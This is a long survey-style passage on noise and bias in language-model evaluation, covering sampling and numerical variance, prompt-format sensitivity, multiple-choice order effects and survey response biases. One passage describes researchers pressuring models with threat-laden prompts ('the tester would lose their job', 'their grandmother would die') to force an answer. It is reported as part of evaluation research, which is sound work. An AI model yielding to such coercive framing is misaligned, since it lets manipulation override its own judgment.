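A model that samples its replies can contradict itself on an identical prompt. Suppose a model answers one exam question correctly 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and a tester collects one reply to each of two wordings of each question. If the wording has no effect, the two replies to a question with success rate p differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% for the first question and 50% for the second, so on average about a third of the results seem to depend on the wording.

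Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from differences in difficulty. Let A be the score on question x in a run with random seed ε, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

The first term on the right measures how much the success rate varies between questions, and the second how much replies to the same question vary. In the two-question exam they are 0.04 and 0.17. Averaging ten replies to each question reduces the 0.17 to 0.017 and leaves the 0.04 unchanged. When Wang compared pairs of models on real benchmarks, variation between replies was usually the larger of the two. In creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output to repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model.

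The choice of questions can mislead a tester as well. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 prompts on random subsets of two benchmarks. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt won on each of five subsets of 200 MMLU questions. A tester who used only one subset could easily have credited the winner's wording with an advantage it didn't have.

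### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not all the variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers in turn, it rounds each of them away and the total stays at 1.

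The order of addition can depend on other people's requests. A server processes many prompts together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a change in batch size can change how the software groups its sums. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove these differences, because they don't come from a random draw.

Differences between set-ups matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two replies differed from that word on.

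Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. In bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points in bfloat16, because it writes much shorter replies and an early difference has less text in which to grow.

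A tester who repeats a prompt under identical conditions can miss this variation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the same reply to a prompt run alone or in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the reply diverged at the 58th token. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero and averaging over several runs. Testers have to do this anyway on commercial models that no longer let users set the temperature.

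### Formats, paraphrases and scoring

The best-known figure for sensitivity to format comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" on 53 tasks, and found a gap of up to 76 percentage points between two formats for LLaMA-2-13B. That result is now historical, and it was extreme even then. With ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 points. Testing more formats can widen such a gap but can't narrow it.

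Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the right option had the highest probability among the valid ones, whatever the model would have written. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether scoring methods like this exaggerate sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates paraphrased by GPT-4o. They scored the open models' multiple-choice answers by option probabilities, and scored two of the free-text benchmarks with programs that extract an answer and compare it with the correct one. Then they had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read every written reply and judge whether it matched the correct answer.

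When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2-9B by option probabilities on ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates, which measures how similarly they rank the models, from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method. A program can therefore score as consistently as a judge if it recognises a correct answer in any form. Hua and colleagues didn't retest LLaMA-2-13B, so nobody knows how much of the 76 points came from scoring.

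A model's accuracy can stay steady across templates while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, and only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. They present these rates as high, but anyone who wants to know whether a model believes a particular answer should worry that correctness changed with the template on about a quarter of the questions.

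In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with free-text answers and stricter paraphrases. Two automatic checks had to confirm that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and human annotators agreed for 92–98% of a sample. Across 13 models from 2025 and earlier, accuracy typically changed by 0–5 points, but on up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings.

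Some of those changes did not involve a right answer. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of questions. It was right on 9.1% in the original wording and on 6.8% by majority vote across wordings, so at most 15.9% of questions can have involved a change to or from a right answer. The other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

Models often succeed on at least one wording of a question, and Faghih and colleagues infer that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. This would be fragmentation, but the evidence is weak. A model with a 30% chance of success on each wording has an 88% chance of at least one success in six. Voting across wordings raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA only from 38.3% to 38.4%, though they report some gain when a model paraphrased the question itself.

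A judge model adds its own variation. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 models judge each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. They measured how much less often each judge agreed with itself across the two instructions than when the instruction stayed the same. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points when the judges decided whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating 91.6% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 73.6% of the time when it was reworded. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had an easier task, since it compared each reply with a known answer, and its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

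Subtracting the disagreement due to noise can hide a real effect of rewording if the judge is noisy. One DeepSeek judge repeated its coherence rating 63.0% of the time when given the same instruction again and 62.8% of the time when the instruction was reworded. The 0.2-point difference doesn't show that rewording has no effect, because the judge's ratings were already inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for judges that repeat their ratings less than 90% of the time under the same instruction.

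More recent models are still sensitive, though some are more sensitive to damaged text than to rewording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest drop in accuracy from each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 0.4 points with paraphrases and by 6.5 with typos and other word-level changes. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 5.7 and 9.3 points, respectively. The paper also estimated the share of variation in correctness that occurs among versions of the same question. This share would be zero for a model that gets the same 80% of questions right in every version, and 100% for one that gets every question right in 80% of the versions. It was above a quarter for both models. Each prompt ran only once, so these shares include any random and numerical variation.

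*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on the original and reworded versions of at least nine of ten moral scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the rate of agreement precisely.

### Why small changes move outputs

A model turns a prompt into lists of numbers called hidden states, which each layer updates. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log probability of the correct answer as a function of the hidden state h. For two prompts with the same meaning, a first-order approximation gives

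|Δ log P| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

where Δh is the difference between the two hidden states and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in h. If the layers gradually brought paraphrases together, Δh would shrink and the two probabilities would have to be close. In the small open models that Liu and Chu examined, the layers did the reverse. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero to about 70.

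A high upper limit doesn't guarantee a large difference in probability, so the growing distance can't by itself explain why an answer changed. Liu and Chu also made the two hidden states identical at a chosen layer, which made the model less sensitive. This is expected, because the later layers compute the answer from those states, and it doesn't explain why training keeps the states apart.

Sadrieh (2026) reports in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that when a model trains on several phrasings of a task, each phrasing produces slightly different adjustments to the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Merging the adjustments to resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variance per example in models where every parameter could be adjusted.

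The computation can also change while the answer stays the same. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "lay" and "eggs" in a question about animals. They then made small edits to the template, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". Even when the answer did not change, 60–80% of the important contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Among the 50 open models they tested, larger ones were less sensitive.

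Most of this evidence suggests that format and paraphrase effects are noise. Sadrieh found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst across all examples, and that the pairing of template and example accounts for 54% of the variability per example. A template should have its own row in one of Elga and Rayo's access tables only if it affects many answers in some related way.

### Correcting a shift for noise

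To find out whether anything remains after the noise, a tester can measure the same shift in several wordings. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, does this for gaps between probabilities that ought to agree, and the method works for other shifts too. Suppose a tester adds an option to a question and records how far the model's log-odds for "release 3" move, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A shift of 0.4 would take a probability of 50% to about 60%. Write d_ik for the shift on item i in wording k, and divide it into a stable part and an error:

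d_ik = μ_i + e_ik

Assume that the errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The average shift over K wordings is μ_i plus the average error, which has variance σ²/K. The expected square of the average shift is therefore μ_i² + σ²/K. Squaring makes errors in either direction count as positive, so even a model with no stable shift would appear to have one. Subtracting the excess and averaging over n items gives

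persistent shift² = (1/n) Σ_i d̄_i² − σ̂²/K

where d̄_i is the average shift on item i, and σ̂² is the variance between wordings, averaged over items. If the result is negative, the tester sets it to zero.

Consider two constructed models. Within each model, every item gives the same three shifts, though not always in the same order.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in three wordings | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4, −0.4, 0 |
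| Squared average shift | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Variance divided by 3 | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| Difference | 0.157 | −0.053 |
| Persistent shift | 0.40 | 0 |

A tester who used only one wording might have recorded 0.4 for both models. But the correction can't remove an error that all the wordings share. If every wording hints that release 2 is to blame, the hint's effect becomes part of μ_i.

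A persistent shift can go in different directions on different items. The average of μ_i² equals the square of the average μ_i plus the variance of μ_i between items. If a model shifts by 0.4 on half of the items and by −0.4 on the other half, its persistent shift is 0.4 but its average shift is zero. In Potash's own tests of seven models, the persistent shift mostly varied between items in this way.

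### Four tests

The effects in the rest of this reference face four questions:

1. Does the shift survive repetition and paraphrase?
2. Does it follow the partition?
3. Does it carry over to other tasks?
4. Does it have a constant direction?

If a shift disappears when the tester averages over repeats and rewordings, it is output noise and the other questions don't arise.

A shift in a model's answers follows the partition if it appears when the tester merges, splits or removes options, but not when the tester only reorders or paraphrases them, and if some rule for beliefs or guesses predicts it. Such a shift is the best evidence for question-relative belief.

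Checking whether a shift in what a model says carries over to what it does helps to tell belief from mixed dispositions. A shift that reliably appears in the model's answers but not in its actions points to mixed dispositions, provided that the payoffs raise the same question. The model that names release 3 as the faulty one and installs it anyway is an example.

A shift is easier to predict when it moves answers in the same direction across questions, but that consistency isn't evidence that the answers express beliefs. A habit such as choosing the first option or agreeing with the user would move many answers together, while beliefs about unrelated subjects have little reason to move the same way.

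### Persistent shifts that are not beliefs

How testers read an answer from a model can also produce a persistent shift. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares small English and Spanish models on versions of one science exam. With the English words "Question" and "Answer" in the prompt, the Spanish model scored 5.3 points below the English one. With prompts in each model's own language and five worked examples, the gap fell to 1.8 points. Under a second scoring rule, the gap fell only from 5.9 to 4.3 points. The English labels had made the first tokens of a Spanish answer improbable but had not affected the later tokens. Part of the gap therefore came from how the testers measured the answer, and repeating the same test would not have removed that part.

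*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains why. Averaging reduces the error from the choice of items, wordings and repeats, but the scoring method stays the same, so its effect remains until the tester tries another method. A readout can also create false stability. An early version of JudgeSense always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have looked perfectly consistent.

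Other persistent shifts are real changes in behaviour but have little to do with belief. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested instructions that told an agent, for example, to think deeply or to be as certain as possible. These instructions consistently increased the models' effort. All four paraphrases of each instruction increased the amount of reasoning in all three models, while control text of the same length left it within 5% of normal.

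A tester can also read too much into a pattern. If the tester assumes a new question or a new disposition for every prompt, the resulting account will fit any set of answers. Yalcin's bare definition had this problem, as did access tables with too many rows.

The method of Qin and colleagues illustrates the problem exactly. It masks words in every possible combination and gives each combination its own term. For two words a and b, let v be the model's score with only the listed words visible. The terms are

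v(none), v(a) − v(none), v(b) − v(none), and v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

The terms add up to v(a, b) whatever the four scores are, even if the scores are random, so the perfect match is no evidence about how the model works. Qin and colleagues rely instead on the finding that the largest 3–5% of the terms nearly reproduce the model's scores, a result the arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

Explanations in terms of belief should also make predictions that could fail. Someone who claims that a new wording raised a finer question should be able to name the cells of that question's partition, and the model should give the same answer when another prompt lists those cells explicitly.

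## The order and labels of the options

A school science test asks which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put this question to Phi-3-mini, a small open model, with the options labelled A to D in that order. It chose A, which is correct. They then rotated the list so that "electrical", "solar" and "light" each came first in turn, labelled A. The model chose A every time, so it gave four different answers to the same question.

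A question flips if reordering the options changes the content that the model chooses. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip.

### Letters and positions

A model that keeps choosing A may favour either the letter or the first position in the list. In an ordinary prompt A always comes first, so moving the answers around doesn't show which. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) took questions from Chilean teachers' exams and put the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. They found that some models tended not to choose D, but could not tell whether those models avoided the letter or the last position.

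Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, changed the labels to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain places in the list. First they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom and a preference for a place would no longer favour one letter. Then they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, which left only the preference for places. For each letter they calculated recall, the share of questions a model gets right when the correct answer has that letter, and they used the standard deviation across letters to measure bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU this was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of the bias came from the letters. Preferences for places were less regular. LLaMA-30B still had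 a strong one without letters, and in some Llama 2 models removing the letters slightly increased the bias.

That generation of models had large biases. Moving every correct answer to A raised LLaMA-30B's score on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. Models from one family, with the same training data, were biased toward different letters, so the frequency of each letter in the training text can't fully explain the bias. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that GPT-4 was also sensitive to order. According to Ok and colleagues, they conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its leading options and the positions of those options determine which one it chooses.

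Much of this early work was based on only the first token of the reply, and *Look at the Text* raised the question of whether written answers were as sensitive. Hanna and Feng (2026) tested this in *A, B, C, or Stable?* They told four models to write out the text of the correct option instead of its letter, and used a program to match the text to the list. On MMLU, this lowered the flip rates by only 2 to 7 percentage points, from between 20% and 55%. A preference for producing a particular letter can't explain the remaining flips, because the models no longer had to produce a letter.

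This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which removing the letters almost eliminated GPT-3.5's bias. But the two tests used different models, and Hanna and Feng left the letters in the list. The tests also measured different things, and one measure can fall a lot while the other hardly changes.

### Flip rate times skew

Suppose a tester asks each question once per rotation of the options, so that every option appears once at every letter. If the model picks the same option each time, it picks each letter once. The letter totals can therefore be uneven only if the model picks different options in different rotations of some questions.

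Write K for the number of options and F for the flip rate. Let f_r be the share of all answers that fall on letter r, and g_r the same share among the questions that flip. The stable questions put exactly 1/K of their answers on each letter, so

f_r = (1 − F) · 1/K + F · g_r

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f_r − 1/K = F · (g_r − 1/K)

and taking the standard deviation across the letters gives

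SD(f) = F × SD(g)

Ok and colleagues call SD(g) the positional skew. The left-hand side is the pooled spread, which measures how unevenly a model's answers are distributed across the letters overall. Calculating these quantities does not require knowing the correct answers.

Take 100 four-option questions, of which 20 flip. The model gives 400 answers. The 80 stable questions put 80 answers on each letter. The other 20 questions produce 80 answers, and suppose that 55% of these go to A and 15% to each of B, C and D, which is 44 and 12. The deviations from an even 25% are 0.30 for A and −0.10 for the rest, so the skew is

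√[(0.30² + 3 × 0.10²) / 4] = 0.173

Multiplying by the flip rate of 0.20 gives a pooled spread of 0.035. This matches the standard deviation of the four letters' shares in the totals, where A has 124 answers (31%) and each other letter has 92 (23%).

Suppose a second model flips on 40 questions, choosing A in 40% of those answers and each other letter in 20%. Its totals are also 124 and 92. A tester who saw only the totals could not tell the two models apart, although the second changes its answer on twice as many questions.

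The identity requires a balanced set of orders. With four orders drawn at random, the product typically differs from the pooled spread by about a sixth, because stable answers no longer fall evenly across positions. Over balanced orders, the spread of recall that Zheng and colleagues used is also the product of the flip rate and a second factor, so it can fall without the model flipping less often. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, the standard deviation of its recall fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the share of questions on which it flipped fell only from 55% to 53%.

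### Near-ties and favourite letters

The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model flips or why its answers favour a letter. To look for explanations, Ok and colleagues ran 41 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks.

More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because every question that flips yields at least one wrong answer. A model that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 40% of them. Accuracy of 75% or lower doesn't limit the flip rate in this way, yet the correlation among four-option results in that range was still −0.88.

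Within a single model, the flips were concentrated on questions whose two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping question has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. Among questions that a model got wrong in every order, the figure was still 76%, so the gap isn't just a sign that the model gets the question wrong. This supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty, but a correlation can't establish that the uncertainty causes the flips.

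The skew had a different source, the models' preference for certain letters. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter preference from 5% of the questions and compared it with the letters that flipping answers landed on in the other 95%. On four-option benchmarks the two had a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means that they favour the same letters in the same proportions. When they scrambled the letters of the estimated preference, the similarity was −0.10. A was always at the top of the list, so the estimated letter preference may include a preference for the first place.

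### Dividing out the letter preference

A tester who knows that a model favours the letter A can correct for this by lowering the probability of A. Zheng and colleagues do this with a method called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior preference for that letter, whatever option it labels, multiplied by the model's probability for the option itself.

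P(letter i | order) ∝ prior(i) × P(option shown at i)

The tester takes a few questions and asks each in every rotation. For each letter, the tester then averages the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Since every option appears once at every letter, the option terms add up to the same total for A as for B, C or D. Any difference between the averages must come from the prior:

prior(i) ∝ exp[ (1/K) Σ_orders log P(letter i | order) ]

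The tester averages these priors over the sample. The tester then asks each remaining question in only one order, divides each letter's probability by that letter's average prior, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, and on a question the model gives A 0.48, B 0.36, and C and D 0.08 each. Dividing by the prior gives 1.2, 1.8, 0.4 and 0.4, so the corrected answer is B, with a probability of 0.47. The correction can replace A only when A's original probability is less than twice that of another option. This fits Zheng and colleagues' observation that most of the answers PriDe changed had low confidence, and that the new answer had usually been in the top two.

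The radiator question shows why such a correction may not remove the flips. In the three rotated orders, Phi-3-mini gave "heat" a probability of 0.44 when "electrical" or "solar" was at A and 0.32 when "light" was at A, and it gave the rest to the option at A. With the same invented prior, "heat" would score higher than "electrical" and "solar", by 2.2 to 1.4 each time, but "light" would still score higher than "heat", by 1.7 to 1.6. The model would no longer choose A in all three orders, but its choice would still depend on the order.

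In benchmarks with at least three options, PriDe reduced the skew by about a third but did not change the average flip rate. With PriDe applied, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started.

### Averaging over reversed orders

Sheng-Lun Wei and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2024. The tester asks the question with the options in one order and again in the reverse order, multiplies the two probabilities that each option received, and picks the option with the largest product. This is equivalent to picking the option with the highest average log probability.

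Reversing the order of four options swaps A with D and B with C. Suppose a model's letter preferences add 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the log scores of A, B, C and D. Each option then gets a total of zero across the two orders, so the bias cancels. If the model favours only A, with additions of 3, −1, −1 and −1, an option that appears at A and D gets 3 − 1 = 2, while one that appears at B and C gets −2, so the preference for A becomes a preference for the options at either end of the list.

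Even so, Ok and colleagues found that reversal removed about a third of the flips. It also made rankings of models more reliable. Without correction, 15.4% of the pairs of models on a benchmark changed places depending on the order of the options. Reversal lowered that figure to 10.6%, while PriDe left it unchanged. The two methods were about equally good at reducing the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answer. That difference fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe, 8.2 with reversal, and 5.3 with PriDe followed by reversal.

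Reversal sometimes stopped a question from flipping by making the model wrong in every order. Suppose the correct answer is "heat", and a model gives "heat" 0.5 and "light" 0.4 when "heat" is at A, but 0.2 and 0.7 when the order is reversed. Multiplying each option's two probabilities gives 0.10 for "heat" and 0.28 for "light". If "light" also has the higher product in the other pairs of orders, the model is always wrong on a question it sometimes got right before. Of the flips that reversal resolved, 39% ended this way. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

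In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen the wrong option most often across the orders. These answers lower an exam score, but for a tester who wants to measure the model's opinion, an answer of "light" in most orders makes "light" the better record, even though it is false. The final answer no longer shows how weak the preference was. Reporting the flip rate before averaging, or the averaged probabilities themselves, would preserve that information.

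### Flips in commercial models

Testers can compare option orders on open models without random sampling. Commercial models may give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester has to compare reordering with plain repetition. Hanna and Feng report both for two commercial and two open models, all at temperature zero. In the table, a question counts as changed unless all four replies agree. They tested reordering on 1,140 MMLU questions and repetition on 100 of those.

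| Model | Direct answer: four orders | Direct answer: four repeats | Reasoning first: four orders | Reasoning first: four repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 0% | 13.1% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 3% | 21.3% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 1% | 33.8% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 10% | 53.3% | 27% |

When the models answered directly, they almost always gave the same answer if asked again, so random variation explains few of the flips. When they reasoned first, many answers changed on repetition alone. Qwen's flip rate of 34% is therefore weak evidence of an order effect, because 21% of its answers changed even when the order stayed the same. Taking a majority vote over the four orders raised the accuracy of the direct answers on MMLU by between 0.3 and 2.8 points, a small gain for four times as many requests.

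Option order may have little effect on more recent commercial models. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the options in four rotated orders, then repeated the first order. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed on 1.7% of questions when the order was repeated and 1.6% when it was changed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering, with figures of 16.8% and 21.0%. Its flip rate over all four orders was 34%, but its answers changed so often on repetition alone that these measurements can't show how much of that came from reordering. None of the three models had a detectable preference for any letter.

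### Causal attention

Most language models use causal attention, which means each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested how this affects reading-comprehension questions by putting the passage either before or after the question and options. Across 21 open models and four datasets, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. Accuracy with the passage last was nearly the same as with no passage.

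Lack of exposure to the second format probably doesn't explain the gap. Models with extra training on instructions had almost the same gap as those without it, and five worked examples raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Failure to recall the options by the end of the passage doesn't explain it either, since the models could repeat them word for word about 95% of the time.

Causal attention is a better explanation. When the options come first, the model computes their hidden states before it reaches the passage and can't update them afterward. The final token can draw on both the options and the passage, but it has to match them in a single step. Ok and Lee tested this by replacing the options' hidden states in the passage-last prompt with those from the passage-first prompt, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Simply repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. When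 they put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. This is well below the score with the passage last, so the block may have disrupted more than the connection they wanted to test.

Reasoning before answering also helps, because the model writes its reasoning after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap was 11.8 points when it answered immediately and 2.0 points when it reasoned first.

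The same restriction applies within a list of options. The model computes its representation of option A without information from B, C and D, but it can use A, B and C when it computes its representation of D. Rotating the list therefore changes what each option's representation can contain, even if the model isn't biased toward any letter. Ok and Lee did not test whether this produces flips.

One of Elga and Rayo's access tables describes the passage effect well. The model can use the passage to choose an option when the passage comes first, but mostly can't when it comes last. The table's rows are justified because the same difference appears across models and datasets, and in questions without options. But the model is failing to take in evidence it has just received, so we can learn little from the effect about how it stores what it already believed.

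### Uncertainty or an in-between state

Reordering the options doesn't change a question's partition, so neither Yalcin's nor Hoek's account of question-relative belief can explain a flipped answer. The exception is an option such as "all of the above", which loses its meaning at the top of the list. Hanna and Feng found such options in 78 of their 1,140 MMLU questions, and a tester should set these questions aside before counting flips.

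The preference for certain letters is persistent, but it looks like a habit of answering, since it pushes answers to unrelated questions towards the same letter. Zheng and colleagues take what remains after the correction to be the model's "true belief about the option content". Their method assumes that such a belief exists and is the same in every order. If that were true, and the tester knew the exact prior for each question, dividing by that prior would remove every flip except exact ties. In practice, the flip rate hardly changed. The average prior may have been too crude for individual questions, or the models may have had no order-independent probabilities to recover. Ok and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is correct.

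Ordinary uncertainty is enough to explain most flips. Someone who gives "heat" and "light" almost equal probability may reasonably guess either, and even the order of the list can settle the choice if they have to make one. A single state of mind then accounts for the choices in every order. Someone in that state also tends to hesitate, give middling probabilities and decline to answer when possible. A model with these dispositions is unsure, and there is no need to say that it half believes each option.

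In an in-between state, the model would have to be confident of "heat" in one order and confident of "light" in another. Some results hint at such cases. When Zheng and colleagues averaged over rotations of the options, some high-confidence answers changed too, so not all the changes were near-ties. Sometimes the new answer was the option that the model had originally ranked last. But a strong enough preference for A would also make a model confident of whatever option is at A. Better candidates for an in-between state are therefore confident answers that change with the order, do so again when the test is repeated, and still change after correcting for the model's letter preference on that question.

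Even these flips would count as mixed dispositions about radiators only if the conflict also appeared when the model wasn't given a list of options. If Phi-3-mini always wrote "heat" when asked without a list, and planned the heating of a room accordingly, its flips would be better evidence about how it answers multiple-choice tests than about its dispositions regarding radiators.

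## Which options are offered

A question such as "Which do you prefer, A or B?" presupposes that the person answering prefers one of them. Someone who is indifferent has no true answer to choose unless the list includes "no preference". Unlike "unsure" in the guitar question, that option adds a missing cell to the partition.

When a model switches to a newly offered neutral answer, the new option may have changed the question, revealed that the model had no preference, or given it a safe reply on a sensitive subject. More than one of these can be true.

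### "Don't know" and the middle of the scale

People with no opinion often choose the middle of a survey scale. If the survey also offers "don't know", they split between the two, and if it drops the middle option, they tend to move to the mild answers on either side. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation respond the same way. They made each change to 126 questions from a US opinion survey and collected 50 answers from each model to each version.

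No model in the study matched the human pattern on all five survey effects, and every model's answers also shifted after changes that people ignore, such as typos. Removing the middle option produced one of the more human-like results. Mild answers increased more in nearly all the models trained on human feedback than in the base Llama 2 models, which lacked that training.

That increase is partly arithmetic. Suppose the five points of a scale receive 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of the answers. If the middle option is removed and the others keep their ratios, the combined share of the two mild options rises from 50% to 71%, even if the model has no special tendency to move to a neighbouring answer. A tester has to compare the observed increase with this proportional one.

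Some survey questions also make little sense for a model, such as how many of your neighbours share your political views. A model has no neighbours, so "don't know" is a better answer than "about half", and a shift from one to the other doesn't indicate a change in opinion.

The number of points on a scale still affects the answers of more recent models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist and collectivist versions of one letter. They used scales with four, five and six points. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages for the three scales had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09, and the differences were statistically significant for five of the six cultural traits. These effects are small, but an average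 can stay the same even when many answers change. This would happen if half the answers slightly favoured each letter and all of them moved to the midpoint when one was added to the scale.

### Political statements with and without a list

In the Political Compass Test, people say how far they agree with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four possible answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts that pushed the model to pick an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, kept the four options but dropped that instruction. Four of their ten models then never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often did so on only 76% of propositions.

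The researchers read 100 of the replies that chose none of the options. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63, for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. The stock disclaimer, repeated across unrelated topics, looks like a safe reply that the models learned in training. But a model that disclaims opinions and then argues for one side has some inclination, so a tester who counted all these replies as neutral would lose information.

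The effect of stronger instructions varied by model. Röttger and colleagues told the models that the tester would lose their job, or that their grandmother would die, unless the model picked an option. The GPT-4 models still almost never picked one. The GPT-3.5 models picked one at least 81% of the time under every forcing instruction. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the instructions included threats.

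Röttger and colleagues then removed the list. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in a blog post, on a podcast or in some similar format. For 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed in most wordings when it had the list but disagreed in most when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same for 23, and neither model went from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

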